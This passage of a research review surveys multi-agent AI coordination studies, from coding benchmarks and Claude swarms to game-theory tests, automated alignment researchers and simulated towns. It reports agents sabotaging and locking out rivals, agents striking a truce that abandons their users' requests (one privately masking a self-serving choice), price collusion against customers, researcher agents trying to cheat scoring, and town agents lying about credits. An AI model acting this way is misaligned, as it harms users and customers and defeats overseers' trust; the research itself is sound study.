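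|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-agent oracle | 62% | 1.00 | 86% | 1.00 |
| Orchestrator with two subagents | 58% | 1.58 | 77% | 1.18 |
| Separate agents told each other's requirements | 56% | 2.74 | 83% | 1.31 |
| One hand-off | 54% | 1.18 | 77% | 1.12 |
| Parallel, with messages | 20% | 1.42 | 63% | 1.43 |
| Parallel, unaware of each other | 16% | 1.17 | 57% | 1.14 |

On the contradictory tasks, each arrangement takes something away from the agents, and one of them also gives something back.

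The orchestrator still reads both requirements, but it can't edit the code and has to delegate each requirement to a subagent, so no single agent writes all the code. Success falls by only two tasks out of 50, which could easily be chance (p = 0.69).

In one design, two agents are told each other's requirements and work without a controller. Both know the whole task and can exchange messages, but they work at the same time on separate copies of the code. They do about as well as the orchestrated team but cost much more to run.

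In a hand-off, one agent finishes before the other starts. Neither is told the other's requirement, but the second agent can read the first one's code and build on it, so there is nothing to merge. This is a two-agent version of Dochkina's fixed order. The hand-off reaches 54%, which isn't significantly below the oracle (p = 0.34), and costs only 18% more.

Two agents that work in parallel and can message each other both start from the original files. Neither can see the other's edits, so each has to ask about the other's requirement. They succeed 20% of the time. When they can't send messages and don't know another agent exists, their success rate falls to 16%.

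The big loss therefore comes when an agent has neither its partner's requirement nor its partner's finished code. Either one is enough to keep most of the oracle's success. The best messaging arrangement, which used a faster channel and told agents to compare plans at fixed points, reached 32% success, well below the 56% reached by agents who were told both requirements (p = 0.002). It beat unaware agents (p = 0.04), but that was one of 18 comparisons on the contradictory tasks, so the evidence is weak.

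Some of the 36-point drop from 56% to 20% may come from differences in the prompts. The better-informed agents also learned from their prompt that their changes would be merged and that both requirements had to hold afterwards, and they were given a command that waits for a reply. Agents with the ordinary messaging prompt learned only that another agent was working on a related requirement.

The losses were smaller on complementary tasks. Unaware agents did significantly worse than the oracle (57% against 86%, p = 0.02). A hand-off reached 77%, but with only 35 tasks its advantage over unaware agents wasn't quite significant (p = 0.065).

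The open-weight models also had their largest drop between working with an orchestrator and exchanging messages. On contradictory tasks, their average success rate was 60% as the oracle, 60% with a hand-off, 48% when told each other's requirements, 46% with an orchestrator, 24% with messages and 19% when unaware. The drop from oracle to unaware agents was significant in all six configurations. Unlike Opus 4.8, these models did much worse with an orchestrator than as the oracle, so the small differences at the top of the table may not hold for other models. Success with a hand-off fell from 60% to 46% when the agents swapped places.

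Giving the two Opus 4.8 agents two turns each didn't help. Success was 50%, and the cost rose to 1.88. When agents were shown the history of earlier edits, they removed at least half of their predecessor's latest additions in 30% of hand-offs, up from 15%. Transcripts suggest that agents often mistook the earlier work for a failed attempt at their own task.

### Halves that work but don't fit

Each side of a contradictory task has its own tests, so it is possible to check whether the unaware agents had written bad code. In Opus 4.8's runs, the first agent's code passed its own tests in 68% of tasks, the second agent's did in 92%, and at least one of them did in 98%. The share of tasks in which both halves worked is therefore:

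68% + 92% − 98% = 62%

The unaware agents wrote two working halves as often as the oracle, a lone agent, wrote a working whole, but their combined code passed only 16% of the time.

Mediratta and colleagues found further support for this when they let the agents run the official tests while working. The oracle's success rate rose to 98%. The unaware agents also each passed their own tests 98% of the time, but their combined code still passed only 38%.

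The researchers also read every failed Opus 4.8 run in these settings. In 92% of the oracle's failures, the agent had written code that didn't do what the tests required, such as putting the logic in the wrong function. In 58% of the parallel agents' failures on contradictory tasks, each half worked alone, but no combination of the two did. Nearly all of these failures produced a merge conflict. In 53% of the parallel agents' failures on complementary tasks, the code merged without a conflict, but the two halves didn't match on a name, the inputs to a function or the shape of the data.

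A better merging tool might save some of this work. Mediratta and colleagues found that merging recovered only a small part of the gap, but the model they used to resolve conflicts has just half a billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. They didn't test how well Opus 4.8 could merge the two halves.

### Good conversations, late reading

Opus 4.8 agents usually discussed the code that both had to change. They did so in 88% of conversations on contradictory tasks and 76% on complementary tasks. They reached a concrete agreement, for example about a name or who would edit what, in 59% of conversations on contradictory tasks and 74% on complementary tasks.

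But the agents read their messages late. Most agents sent a message before they started editing, yet recipients read only about a fifth of messages before making their own first edit, and never read about a third. The agents had to run a command to check for messages, and they did so mainly at the start and end of their work. Late reading can't fully explain the poor coordination, because CooperBench delivered messages automatically and they didn't raise success there either.

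Agents also struggled to act on what they had agreed. On contradictory tasks, 61% of the runs with a concrete agreement still ended in a merge conflict. Sometimes the agents settled on a good design, then each wrote a slightly different version of it into the same function. In other runs, each left the merging to the other. Khatua and colleagues found similar problems when they examined 50 failed CooperBench runs. In 42% of them, an agent had clearly explained what it was doing, but its partner carried on as if it hadn't. In another 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised.

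Agents agreed more easily on who would edit the disputed code when they were told both requirements. They chose an owner in 85% of contradictory tasks, and merge conflicts became much rarer. Runs with an owner passed 61% of the time, compared with 29% without one, but only about seven runs had no owner. In 15% of runs, one agent did all the work and the other withdrew, in effect recreating the single-agent oracle.

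### Narrowing the gap

The original CooperBench scores come from 2025 models, and newer models do much better. *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that pairs of GPT-5.5 agents solved 59.1% of the tasks, and that a team with a lead agent solved 74.4%. Plain pairs still scored lower than a single GPT-5.5 agent, which scored between the two.

These percentages leave out 183 of the 652 tasks because Du and colleagues judged those 183 faulty. In one of them, the description names an option "compress", but the hidden test checks for "compression". Lone agents and pairs would both tend to fail such a test, so faulty tasks probably made the original gap look smaller in percentage points. They also make it risky to compare the new scores directly with the old ones.

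The clearest evidence that the gap persists comes from 47 tasks on which every arrangement used Claude Opus 4.6. One agent solved 26 and a plain pair of agents solved 13. Khatua and colleagues had found the same halving with older models.

Du and colleagues' system, Relic, solved 28 of the 47 with two agents and no leader. Agents that run into a problem can propose a rule, such as requiring a review before anyone changes shared code, and software enforces the rules the group adopts. The two agents also merge their work, test the merged version and both approve it before submitting. Both therefore see the finished whole, as the second agent does in a hand-off, and this may explain much of the improvement. Relic solved only two more tasks than the single agent, which could be chance. Its score on the full benchmark, 79.1%, isn't directly comparable with GPT-5.5's because Relic used a different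 model. The researchers also looked for faulty tasks while running Relic, which had passed only 21 of the 183 they removed.

Agents could also send more useful messages. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that tell each other only which action they prefer with agents that also give probabilities. Sharing probabilities can matter even for perfect reasoners, as a simplified version of the paper's example shows. Alice and Bob have to answer yes or no. Alice has the first and third clues, Bob has the second, and each clue makes sense only in light of the earlier ones. Suppose Alice's first clue puts the chance of "yes" at 70%, Bob's lowers it to 55%, and Alice's last clue lowers it to 45%, so the best answer is "no".

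If they exchange percentages, Alice can work out Bob's clue from his 55% and get to 45%. If they exchange only answers, both say "yes". But Bob would have said "yes" whatever his clue was, so Alice learns nothing from his answer and can't interpret her last clue. They settle on "yes". With these numbers, agents that exchange only answers make the wrong choice in a quarter of cases.

This works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that answers an agent rates at 70% are right about 70% of the time. When Shi and colleagues tried it with language models on the split maze, having the models state probabilities was often no more useful than having them name a move. Correcting the probabilities for each model's biases consistently improved results.

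### Is the oracle a fair yardstick?

Mediratta and colleagues use the oracle in ParallACT to test whether a model could do the job if it knew everything. The oracle reads requests that would normally belong to different people, so it may be unfair to judge separate agents against it. They acknowledge that it is unrealistic and call it an "oracle" for that reason. Collecting the requests of thousands of developers in one place would create a bottleneck and a single point of failure.

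The 62% shows that Opus 4.8 can often write code that meets both requirements, so the failures of separate agents need another explanation. The 46-point gap between the oracle and the unaware agents measures what the project loses when nobody shares information. That loss comes mostly from the setting and doesn't necessarily mean that the agents are bad at coordinating. In the Ansible task, each unaware agent wrote a function that passed its own tests. Nothing in its instructions suggested that someone else was changing the same lines, so even an excellent human programmer would probably have failed.

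The 20% for agents that could send messages is better evidence about the agents themselves, because they could have copied their requirements into their first messages. That would have given them most of the information the better-informed agents had.

The gap also doesn't show how much work an ordinary software team would lose, because Mediratta and colleagues deliberately chose requirements that clash. That choice also affects their argument that hand-offs would be hopeless with 100 agents, since each would have to wait for 99 others. An agent needs to wait only for those whose changes overlap with its own, and ParallACT doesn't measure how many that would be.

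In one respect, the test is easier than many real situations, because the two developers want compatible things and their agents have no reason to hide anything from each other. The rice traders did have a reason to hide their numbers, so a better way to exchange messages wouldn't necessarily have led them to share what they knew.

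## What do swarms of equal agents reveal about coordination?

The coding tests in ParallACT and CooperBench mostly involved two agents. In a swarm, dozens of agents with equal status work in one environment, usually as copies of the same model with the same prompt. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), published in August by the company's Frontier Red Team, describes experiments with groups of three to 80 Claude agents. In most of the experiments, the agents had to divide the work themselves. They coped well when they could work separately or when they all benefited from doing the same thing. They did much worse when each agent had to do something different, or when one agent had information the others lacked.

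### 266 flaws against 21

In one experiment, Anthropic had 45 agents search for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine (a simulated computer), the same prompt and access to a shared forum. The agents chose where to look and reviewed each other's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided whether each flaw was new and genuine. For comparison, Anthropic also ran isolated agents in parallel and assigned them parts of the code to search.

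With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the swarm found 266 flaws and the isolated agents found 21. That is nearly 13 times as many, but the swarm also used 27 million tokens and the isolated agents only 6.5 million. The number of flaws per million tokens was:

- swarm: 266 / 27 ≈ 9.9
- isolated agents: 21 / 6.5 ≈ 3.2

So the swarm had about four times the budget and found about three times as much per token.

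Part of that remaining advantage came from being free to look anywhere. The isolated agents had to stay in the core directories, which hold each project's main code, and roughly half of the flaws the swarm found were outside them. Within the core directories, the swarm found about 133 flaws, or 4.9 per million tokens. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable on this basis, as does Anderson. The swarm's rate is still one and a half times that of the isolated agents, even though its 27 million tokens include those it used on other directories. But the isolated agents found only 21 flaws, so their true rate could be anywhere from about 2 to 5 per million tokens.

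The experiment did not include a group of 45 agents that could search anywhere but had no forum, so it's impossible to tell how much the communication helped. The agents did build tools for themselves and specialise in particular kinds of flaw, and Anthropic expects such specialisation to beat uncoordinated searching in future. The choice of model also mattered a lot, since a swarm of Claude Opus 4.8 agents found only 41 flaws.

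The swarm found 12 of the 21 flaws that the isolated agents found, so adding their results to the swarm's would have contributed just nine new flaws. Anthropic still calls the two methods largely complementary because only those 12 flaws turned up in both searches.

Coordination may matter more in a real cyberattack than in this search. Anderson points out that a group can do more before the defenders respond. An agent that finds one weakness can also have another agent look for a second one that makes the first more useful. In Anthropic's test, each flaw counted separately, and an agent that missed one didn't harm the other agents' work.

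### Eighty agents and one game

To test swarms on a large program whose parts depend on each other, Anthropic had them build a text-based fantasy game that people could play in a web browser. Each swarm had 10 to 80 agents, a forum, a shared code repository and 12 hours. Anthropic tried five models and three prompts. The basic prompt told the agents to form teams and work together. The second listed the teams to form, such as programming, artistic direction and play testing. The third made one agent the CEO and told the others to take assignments from it.

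All the games were bad. They ran at the wrong speed for people, had baffling interfaces and were very hard to learn. The prompts made little difference, but the models worked together in very different ways, which Anthropic measured with two numbers.

The first is the merge rate, the share of pull requests that the swarm had merged by the end. An agent opens a pull request to propose changes to the shared program, and the changes take effect when somebody merges them into the main version.

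The second is code sharing, which measures how much an agent works on the same files as others. If an agent wrote a fraction w of a file, its code sharing for that file is 1 − w, the fraction that others wrote. Its overall score is an average across files, with each file weighted by w:

code sharing = Σ w(1 − w) / Σ w

Suppose an agent wrote all of one file and 20% of another. Its score would be (1 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (1 + 0.2) ≈ 0.13. The weighting means an agent can't look collaborative by making a few small edits to someone else's file. An agent that wrote 20% of both files would score 0.8. Anthropic reports the score of the median agent in each swarm.

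The two oldest models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, worked on the same files but rarely merged their changes. In swarms of 80, they opened 876 and 980 pull requests and left most of them unfinished, often because the changes conflicted. Their merge rates also fell steeply as the swarms grew. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their pull requests, but the median agent worked almost entirely in its own files, where other agents' changes could not conflict with its own. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with a fair amount of shared code, though that amount was high only relative to the other models.

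A high merge rate can therefore mean that agents resolve conflicts well or that they avoid them. Avoiding conflicts can be reasonable, since human programmers also divide a project into parts with separate owners. But problems arise when the parts have to fit together, and neither the merge rate nor code sharing measures whether they do. Sonnet 5 had the best combination of scores, but its games were also poor.

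The CEO prompt is weak evidence against hierarchy. The commentary *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) argues that this CEO was only a role in a prompt, with no power to cancel work, manage a budget or keep a definitive list of tasks. Cursor's planners, by contrast, did assign the work.

Swarms can do very well on jobs that are easier to split. In July, Anthropic tested teams of Claude Opus 5 agents on the web-search test BrowseComp. One agent in each team was called the lead, but all had the same tools and saw the whole task. Ten agents scored 93.6%, 3.1 percentage points more than the best single agent. Anthropic estimated that they were also 5.9 times as fast as a single agent with a large token budget, though they cost more.

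### The same choice, many times over

When 30 copies of one model started work on an early version of the game at the same moment, 18 created branches (separate lines of work in the repository) with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop where agents could choose any subject, several agents across several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked each agent in a swarm to make something impressive, over half built either a ray tracer (a program that draws realistic light) or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar problems, even though they could have compared notes.

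Copies don't have to communicate to make the same choice. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and two copies with the same context start from the same probabilities. If a copy picks option i with probability pᵢ, the chance that two copies pick the same option is:

p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …

The branch names suggest that each copy picks the favourite with a probability of about 0.6, so two copies would both pick it about 36% of the time, even with separate random numbers.

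Being identical helps agents when they need to match and hurts when they need to differ. Suppose two copies must take different jobs, and there are only two jobs. If each picks the first job with probability p, they end up with different jobs with probability 2p(1 − p). That is only 18% if p is 0.9, and it can never be more than 50%. Better reasoning can't get identical agents past that limit unless something distinguishes them, such as a number, a message or a different history. Predicting the other agent's choice doesn't help much either because, as *Theory of Scene* (2026) explains, an agent that predicts a copy of itself gets back its own uncertainty about which option to take.

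*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in single-round games. Copies of a model played together without communicating and were told that the other players were running on the same model. The researchers scored the results on a scale where 0 is a Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own), 1 is the best possible joint result and −1 is the worst. Several small open-weight models scored above 0 when two players had to choose the same action and below −0.5 when they had to choose different ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna beat the equilibrium in nearly every kind of two-player game, so stronger models can overcome much of this problem. The researchers didn't test those two in larger teams, where most of the small models did badly.

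#### One warning, one crowded road

The cost of similar choices can last a long time. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini commute on two identical roads every day. If n of the N drivers take a road, the trip lasts:

20 + 80 × n/N minutes

With 25 drivers on each road, everyone's trip takes 60 minutes. When a daily message named the road that had been less crowded the day before, the average was 64 minutes. When the message also warned that many drivers were expected to see the tip and switch to that road, nearly all the agents avoided it, and the average rose to 95 minutes. With 47 drivers on one road and three on the other, a driver on the crowded road needs 95.2 minutes and could cut this to 26.4 by being the only one to switch. Hardly any of these drivers switched, even after 100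 rounds.

Twelve groups of people, 240 in all, stayed close to an even split between the roads, including those who got the warning. In groups of 15 agents and five people, the people increasingly took the emptier road and averaged 44 minutes, compared with 80 for the agents. Warning only some of the agents also helped. Groups of 20 agents averaged 71 minutes when all of them got plain travel times. When five got the tip with the warning instead, the average fell to 65 because the two sets of agents tended to choose different roads.

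The complete jam depended on the model and its settings. Claude Haiku and Gemini agents also became less willing to follow the tip after the warning, but they didn't get stuck on one road. Neither did the GPT agents when the researchers turned on reasoning mode.

#### Flooded queues and matched prices

Anthropic saw a similar failure when it asked agents to manage queues of jobs on a system with limited bandwidth. Agents that could not coordinate with each other set up programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

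Similarity among the agents is only part of the explanation. Each agent had a reason to ask more often if the others did, and a varied group of people might also have flooded the system. The payoffs matter in the same way in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026), where three or four agents repeatedly decided whether to use a resource that could serve only one or two of them. Larger models overloaded it 72.5% of the time and smaller ones 53.8%, although the two groups of runs also differed in other ways. If three agents share a resource with room for one, and each independently asks for it with probability 1/3, they overload it only 25.9% of the time. Mori and Johnson attribute the higher rates to agents reasoning alike about the same history.

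The researchers designed the random rule to protect the resource, but they told the agents to maximise their own payoff. An agent scored a point for using the resource when it wasn't overloaded or for staying away when it was. With three agents and room for one, selfish players who choose independently would each try to use the resource half the time and overload it in 50% of rounds. The smaller models' result is close to that rate, so it isn't clear evidence of similar reasoning. The larger models' result is harder to explain by payoffs alone.

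When agents set prices, their similarity helps them at their customers' expense. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same product at the same wholesale cost, and told each to maximise its own profit. Economists call this Bertrand competition, and in the simplest version the sellers undercut each other until the price falls to cost. When the agents had a private channel, they had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, they still matched each other's prices to the penny through the public listings. The agreement on minimum prices is much clearer evidence of collusion than the matching, because sellers who compete all the way down to cost also end up with equal prices. Nobody had to direct the agents, because higher prices served each one's goal and they could all reach them by doing the same thing.

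#### Would more communication help?

Communication lets copies divide up the work, but it also lets them follow each other. Anthropic ran a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but all do better if they cooperate. The agents could talk. They settled on one strategy, then all defected at the same time, which ruined their scores.

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) measures how far agents move from their independent choices when they can see what others recommend. The agents moved about nine times as far as people when this influence was weak and four times as far when it was strong. The human figures are only a rough benchmark because they come from an earlier experiment with music downloads, in which people saw different material and did a different task. Reasoning models were much less easily influenced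 than other models.

Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more than these swarms, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude. But when many copies of a model face the same situation, a mistake by one is still likely to be made by many. Anderson therefore recommends always monitoring a group of agents with a different model from theirs, ideally one from a different family, so that the monitor is less likely to fail when they do.

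### When one agent has the decisive fact

Copies of a model can also start with different information, as they did in the split mazes. In a hidden-profile task, the facts that everyone knows favour a wrong answer, and the facts that point to the right one are scattered among the members. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built 65 such tasks for AI agents. In one of them, four agents have to choose where to evacuate people:

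1. All four agents read the same seven facts. West City has hotels with supplies and lies across a bridge. East Town has shelter and volunteers and lies beyond a tunnel. North Hill has a school without much privacy, and a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to it, though there is also a driveway.
2. Each agent also reads one fact that the others don't have. The river is just below the bridge. A dam upstream is about to release water. A supply truck was heading for the tunnel. A huge fire has stopped that truck.
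3. Each agent makes a choice before any discussion. North Hill looks like the worst option, so hardly any agent picks it.
4. The agents discuss the decision. If they put the private facts together, they can work out that the bridge is about to flood and the tunnel is probably blocked, which leaves North Hill.
5. The agents choose again, and the researchers compare the result with that of a single agent that had all 11 facts from the start.

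Nobody tells the agents that their information differs. An agent given information only about the river has no obvious reason to treat it as important, but still has to mention it.

Across 15 models, groups were right 30.1% of the time after discussion, while single agents with all the facts were right 80.7% of the time. The models are from 2025 or earlier. On three of the tasks, Li and colleagues also tested people:

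| | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 agents | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

Discussion closed just over half the gap for people and about a third for the agents. Li and colleagues found that agents could use a fact once one of them had mentioned it, but they rarely asked what others knew and settled too early on what they all already knew. Larger groups did worse. A simple set of rules for the discussion helped considerably, so part of the loss comes from how the agents talk rather than how well they reason.

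In Anthropic's version, groups of four Claude agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates, investments or properties. Anthropic ran 400 episodes for each model and counted how often a majority voted for the better option. Groups of Mythos 5 agents succeeded about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models between 17% and 36%, which is worse than the 50% expected from choosing at random. Single agents with all the facts were right nearly 100% of the time, so the coordination gap is about 15 percentage points for Mythos 5 and more than 60 for every other model.

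Anthropic concludes that success on this task rises with a model's intelligence. Its results leave room for doubt, because one model did far better than all the others. Li and colleagues found that neither a model's size nor its accuracy when working alone reliably predicted how well it did in a group. But Mythos 5's results do show that a group of agents can solve most of these tasks without a controller to collect the facts.

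Listening to a lone dissenter helps only if the dissenter is honest. In another Anthropic experiment, an agent made decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports partly overlapped, so a careful agent could notice when one scout contradicted the others. Nobody told the agent that any scout might be unreliable. As the rate of lying increased, Mythos 5's accuracy on the route task stayed near 85%, while that of the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

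An agent that dismisses whoever disagrees with the majority will do well in the experiment with the liar and badly in the one with a hidden profile. Telling agents to be more trusting or more sceptical in general would therefore fix one problem and worsen the other. Human institutions attach trust to particular people and circumstances, for example through reputations and courts. Anthropic notes that agents have no equivalent yet.

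### Three requests that can't all succeed

The agents in the swarms so far mostly shared a goal or had similar ones. Anthropic also put agents in direct conflict. Three copies of a model each had to rewrite the same Python server program, one in Rust, one in Go and one in TypeScript. The agents didn't know about each other at the start. Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model, each lasting up to four hours.

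Every model quickly took the others' changes for deliberate interference and began to sabotage them. Anthropic sorted the endings into four kinds. In a settlement by force, one agent locked the others out. In a settlement by passivity, all but one gave up. In a truce, all three agreed on a way to end the conflict. The remaining episodes ended without a settlement.

About 98% of the Mythos 5 episodes ended in a truce. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were still unsettled after four hours. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly reached some kind of settlement within two hours. In many successful truces, the agents apologised in writing, undid the damage and asked for a human to step in.

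The 98% figure overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was. It includes episodes in which one of the model's agents won by force and then reversed what it had done, which Anthropic counted as truces. Anthropic concludes that models better at carrying out tasks aren't necessarily better at cooperating and may use force sooner.

Agents can also agree to a truce that ignores their users' requests. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents agreed to hold a contest and keep whichever version of the program ran fastest. In one episode, the agent working in Rust proposed the contest because it expected Rust to win, and it reminded itself in its private reasoning not to look as if it was choosing the measure to suit itself. The other two agents accepted the result and abandoned their users' requests. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* treats this as a failure of delegation. Only one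 version could replace the program, so at least two of the three users were bound to be disappointed, but the agents had no authority to decide which two. An orchestrator that had read all three requests could have raised the conflict before any agent wrote code.

Anthropic says behaviour it observed in real use inspired this experiment, but the rate of truces can't show how often such conflicts happen, because the researchers deliberately chose incompatible tasks. They also gave every agent full control of the server. With ordinary limits on access, the agents would have had fewer ways to fight.

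### Nine researchers and a list of directions

A small amount of central planning may be enough to stop copies of a model from all doing the same thing. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents research how to train a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one, a problem in AI alignment. People may one day face a similar problem in supervising AI systems more capable than they are. Each agent had its own workspace, ran its own experiments and shared findings and code with the others through a forum and a storage system.

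The researchers scored each method by how much of the performance gap it recovered:

(trained model's score − weak teacher's score) / (best achievable score − weak teacher's score)

The best achievable accuracy is what the strong model reaches when it trains on correct answers. Suppose the teacher gets 60% of questions right and the strong model could reach 80%. A method that gets the strong model to 75% scores 0.75, because it gains 15 of the 20 possible percentage points.

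Two human researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and reached 0.23. The nine agents reached 0.97 in five days, working 800 hours in total at a cost of about $18,000. The effort was unequal, since two people working eight hours a day would have put in 112 hours. No run used a single agent or nine isolated ones, so the 0.97 doesn't show how much the agents gained from working as a group.

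Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) compared two ways of starting a group of nine agents. In one, the researchers gave each agent a different and deliberately vague direction, such as using tools that examine a model's inner workings or changing the weight of different examples in the training data. In the other, the agents started without directions. The agents with directions improved faster and ended with a higher score. Those without directions soon settled on similar ideas, though they still reached almost three times the human score.

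Wen and colleagues tracked this narrowing with Shannon entropy, a measure of variety. They sorted the agents' ideas into 11 families of methods and calculated:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of agents working on family i. Nine agents on nine different families give an entropy of 3.17 bits, and nine agents on the same one give 0. Entropy fell quickly in the group without directions, as the agents crowded into a few families such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers.

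Planning the agents' work in more detail made their results worse. In earlier trials, agents that had to follow a fixed sequence of steps did worse than agents that could organise their own work, because they couldn't stop to check a doubtful assumption with a small test before running a full experiment. Giving the agents specific ideas in advance also worked much worse than giving them vague directions.

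On problems the agents hadn't worked on, the winning method scored 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. When the researchers tried one of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, it made no significant difference. The agents had relied partly on tricks that suited the small models and datasets they were given. Some agents also tried to cheat the scoring, and the researchers disqualified those results.

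A larger study from August makes the case for assigned directions less certain. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in small models. The 30 runs that started from an experienced researcher's idea did about as well as the 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either.

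The teams in this study also raised their scores while their entropy, a measure of variety, stayed roughly level or fell slightly. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods they proposed used the same basic kind of training. Copies that converge on a good approach can still improve by refining it.

The two studies conflict less than they first appear to. The human ideas in August were specific proposals, and specific ideas had already done badly in the April trials. The August teams also began with a shared survey of earlier research and could see a ranking of every method tried so far, which may have given them some of the guidance that the vague directions provided in April. The April comparison used only one team of nine for each way of starting, so luck may have affected the result.

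Chen and colleagues also tested whether the agents benefited from reading each other's results. On sycophancy, a team with the forum closed 23.3% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while a team without it closed 17.1%. They ran each version only once and call the result suggestive.

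## What do simulated societies that run for weeks show?

Anthropic's swarms mostly had a job to finish within hours, whereas the agents in a simulated society have no common task. Each has its own role, memory and needs, and researchers leave them together for days or weeks and record what happens. This is a natural way to study propensity, meaning what an agent tends to do when nobody directs it, rather than what it can do. But the researchers also write the roles, the laws and the list of possible actions, which all influence how the agents behave.

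### A party in Smallville

The best-known simulated society is Smallville, the town that Park and colleagues described in *Generative Agents* in 2023. Its twenty-five agents ran on GPT-3.5 for two simulated days. Each started with a paragraph about its job, its habits and the people it knew.

GPT-3.5 could read only a few pages at a time, so the hard part was giving the agents a past. The software wrote everything an agent saw or did into a long list of dated sentences, called the memory stream. Before each decision, it retrieved the memories with the highest scores, where

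score = recency + importance + relevance

and each term ran from 0 to 1. Recency faded with the time since the agent last recalled the memory. The model itself rated importance, so a break-up counted for more than brushing one's teeth. Relevance measured how close the memory was in meaning to the current situation. Now and then, when enough important things had happened, the agent also reflected, which meant drawing general conclusions from recent memories and storing them in the same list. To plan, it sketched the day in broad strokes, divided the sketch into shorter blocks and revised it if something came up.

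The researchers made one agent, a café owner called Isabella, want to hold a Valentine's Day party. Isabella invited customers and friends, and some of them told others. By the end, 12 other agents had heard about the party, and five of them came. Three of the seven who stayed away said they were busy, and the other four had sounded interested but never planned to go. The researchers asked every agent what it knew about the party, then checked its memory for a conversation in which it could have learned this.

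They tested the architecture separately by interviewing the agents and asking 100 people to rank the answers by believability. The full design ranked highest, followed by the version without reflection and then the version without reflection or planning. Answers from crowd workers playing the same characters came fourth, and agents with no memory, reflection or planning came last.

This experiment measured whether an agent sounded like its character, not whether the town behaved like a real one. Crowd workers playing a stranger are also an easy baseline to beat. The stripped-down agents gave interviews but never lived in the town, so nobody knows whether news of the party would have spread without reflection. There is also some doubt about the conversations, because an early version of the code worked much like Script mode, and if one model wrote both sides of an invitation, no one had to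 persuade the guest.

Project Sid, which the company Altera described in 2024, ran groups of up to about a thousand agents in the video game Minecraft. The agents took on different jobs, voted on tax rules and passed on a joke religion that the researchers had planted. The simulations had more agents than Smallville but did not run much longer.

### Five worlds with the same rules

In the spring of 2026, the New York company Emergence AI ran a simulated society for 15 days. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) compares this with Project Sid, which ran for four hours of real time. The company built five copies of a town with more than 40 locations and put ten agents in each. Four towns each ran on a different model, and the fifth used a mix of all four. Everything else was the same, including the agents' names, roles and starting money.

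Each agent had more than 120 tools, some of which worked only in certain locations, such as research tools at the library. The agents could also read real news and search the internet. They kept three kinds of memory: a record of events, a diary, and notes on their relationships.

An agent's energy fell constantly, and the agent died if it reached zero. Recharging cost credits. Each agent started with three and could earn more by describing its achievements at regular meetings, where the others voted on who deserved a grant. Agents could also give each other credits or steal them. They could propose new laws, new tools or the removal of a resident, and a proposal passed if at least 70% of all agents supported it. The proposer counted as one vote, so in a town of ten a proposal needed six more.

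The towns ended up in very different states. The crime counts in the table come from Emergence AI's online report, *Emergence World*, and the other figures come mainly from the paper. A crime is a successful punch, theft or arson.

| Model | Alive at the end | Crimes | New articles in the constitution | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 32 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 12 | 5 |
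| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (all dead in about four days) | 183 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0 (all dead within seven days) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 15 | 12 |

The Gemini and Grok towns both averaged about 46 crimes a day. Gemini's total was far higher because Grok's agents had only four days. The GPT-5 Mini agents were peaceful, but they died because they didn't do what was necessary to survive.

The crime count for the mixed town is uncertain because the online report gives 352, the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237, and neither explains the difference. The paper also attributes 28 arsons to one agent in that breakdown but 56 elsewhere. Other reported figures measure something different. For example, the 1,018 violations reported for the Gemini town come from a language model's classification of every logged action, and they include failed attempts and later mentions of the same crime.

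Claude's town had the fewest recorded crimes but the most confirmed lies, with 18. Typically, an agent announced that it had no credits and would soon shut down, and asked several others to send it one, when the town's ledger showed that it still had some. The 18 lies come from only a handful of episodes, because the researchers counted a lie told to five agents as five. They excluded 11 messages from two experiments in which Claude agents deliberately spread false claims to see who would check them.

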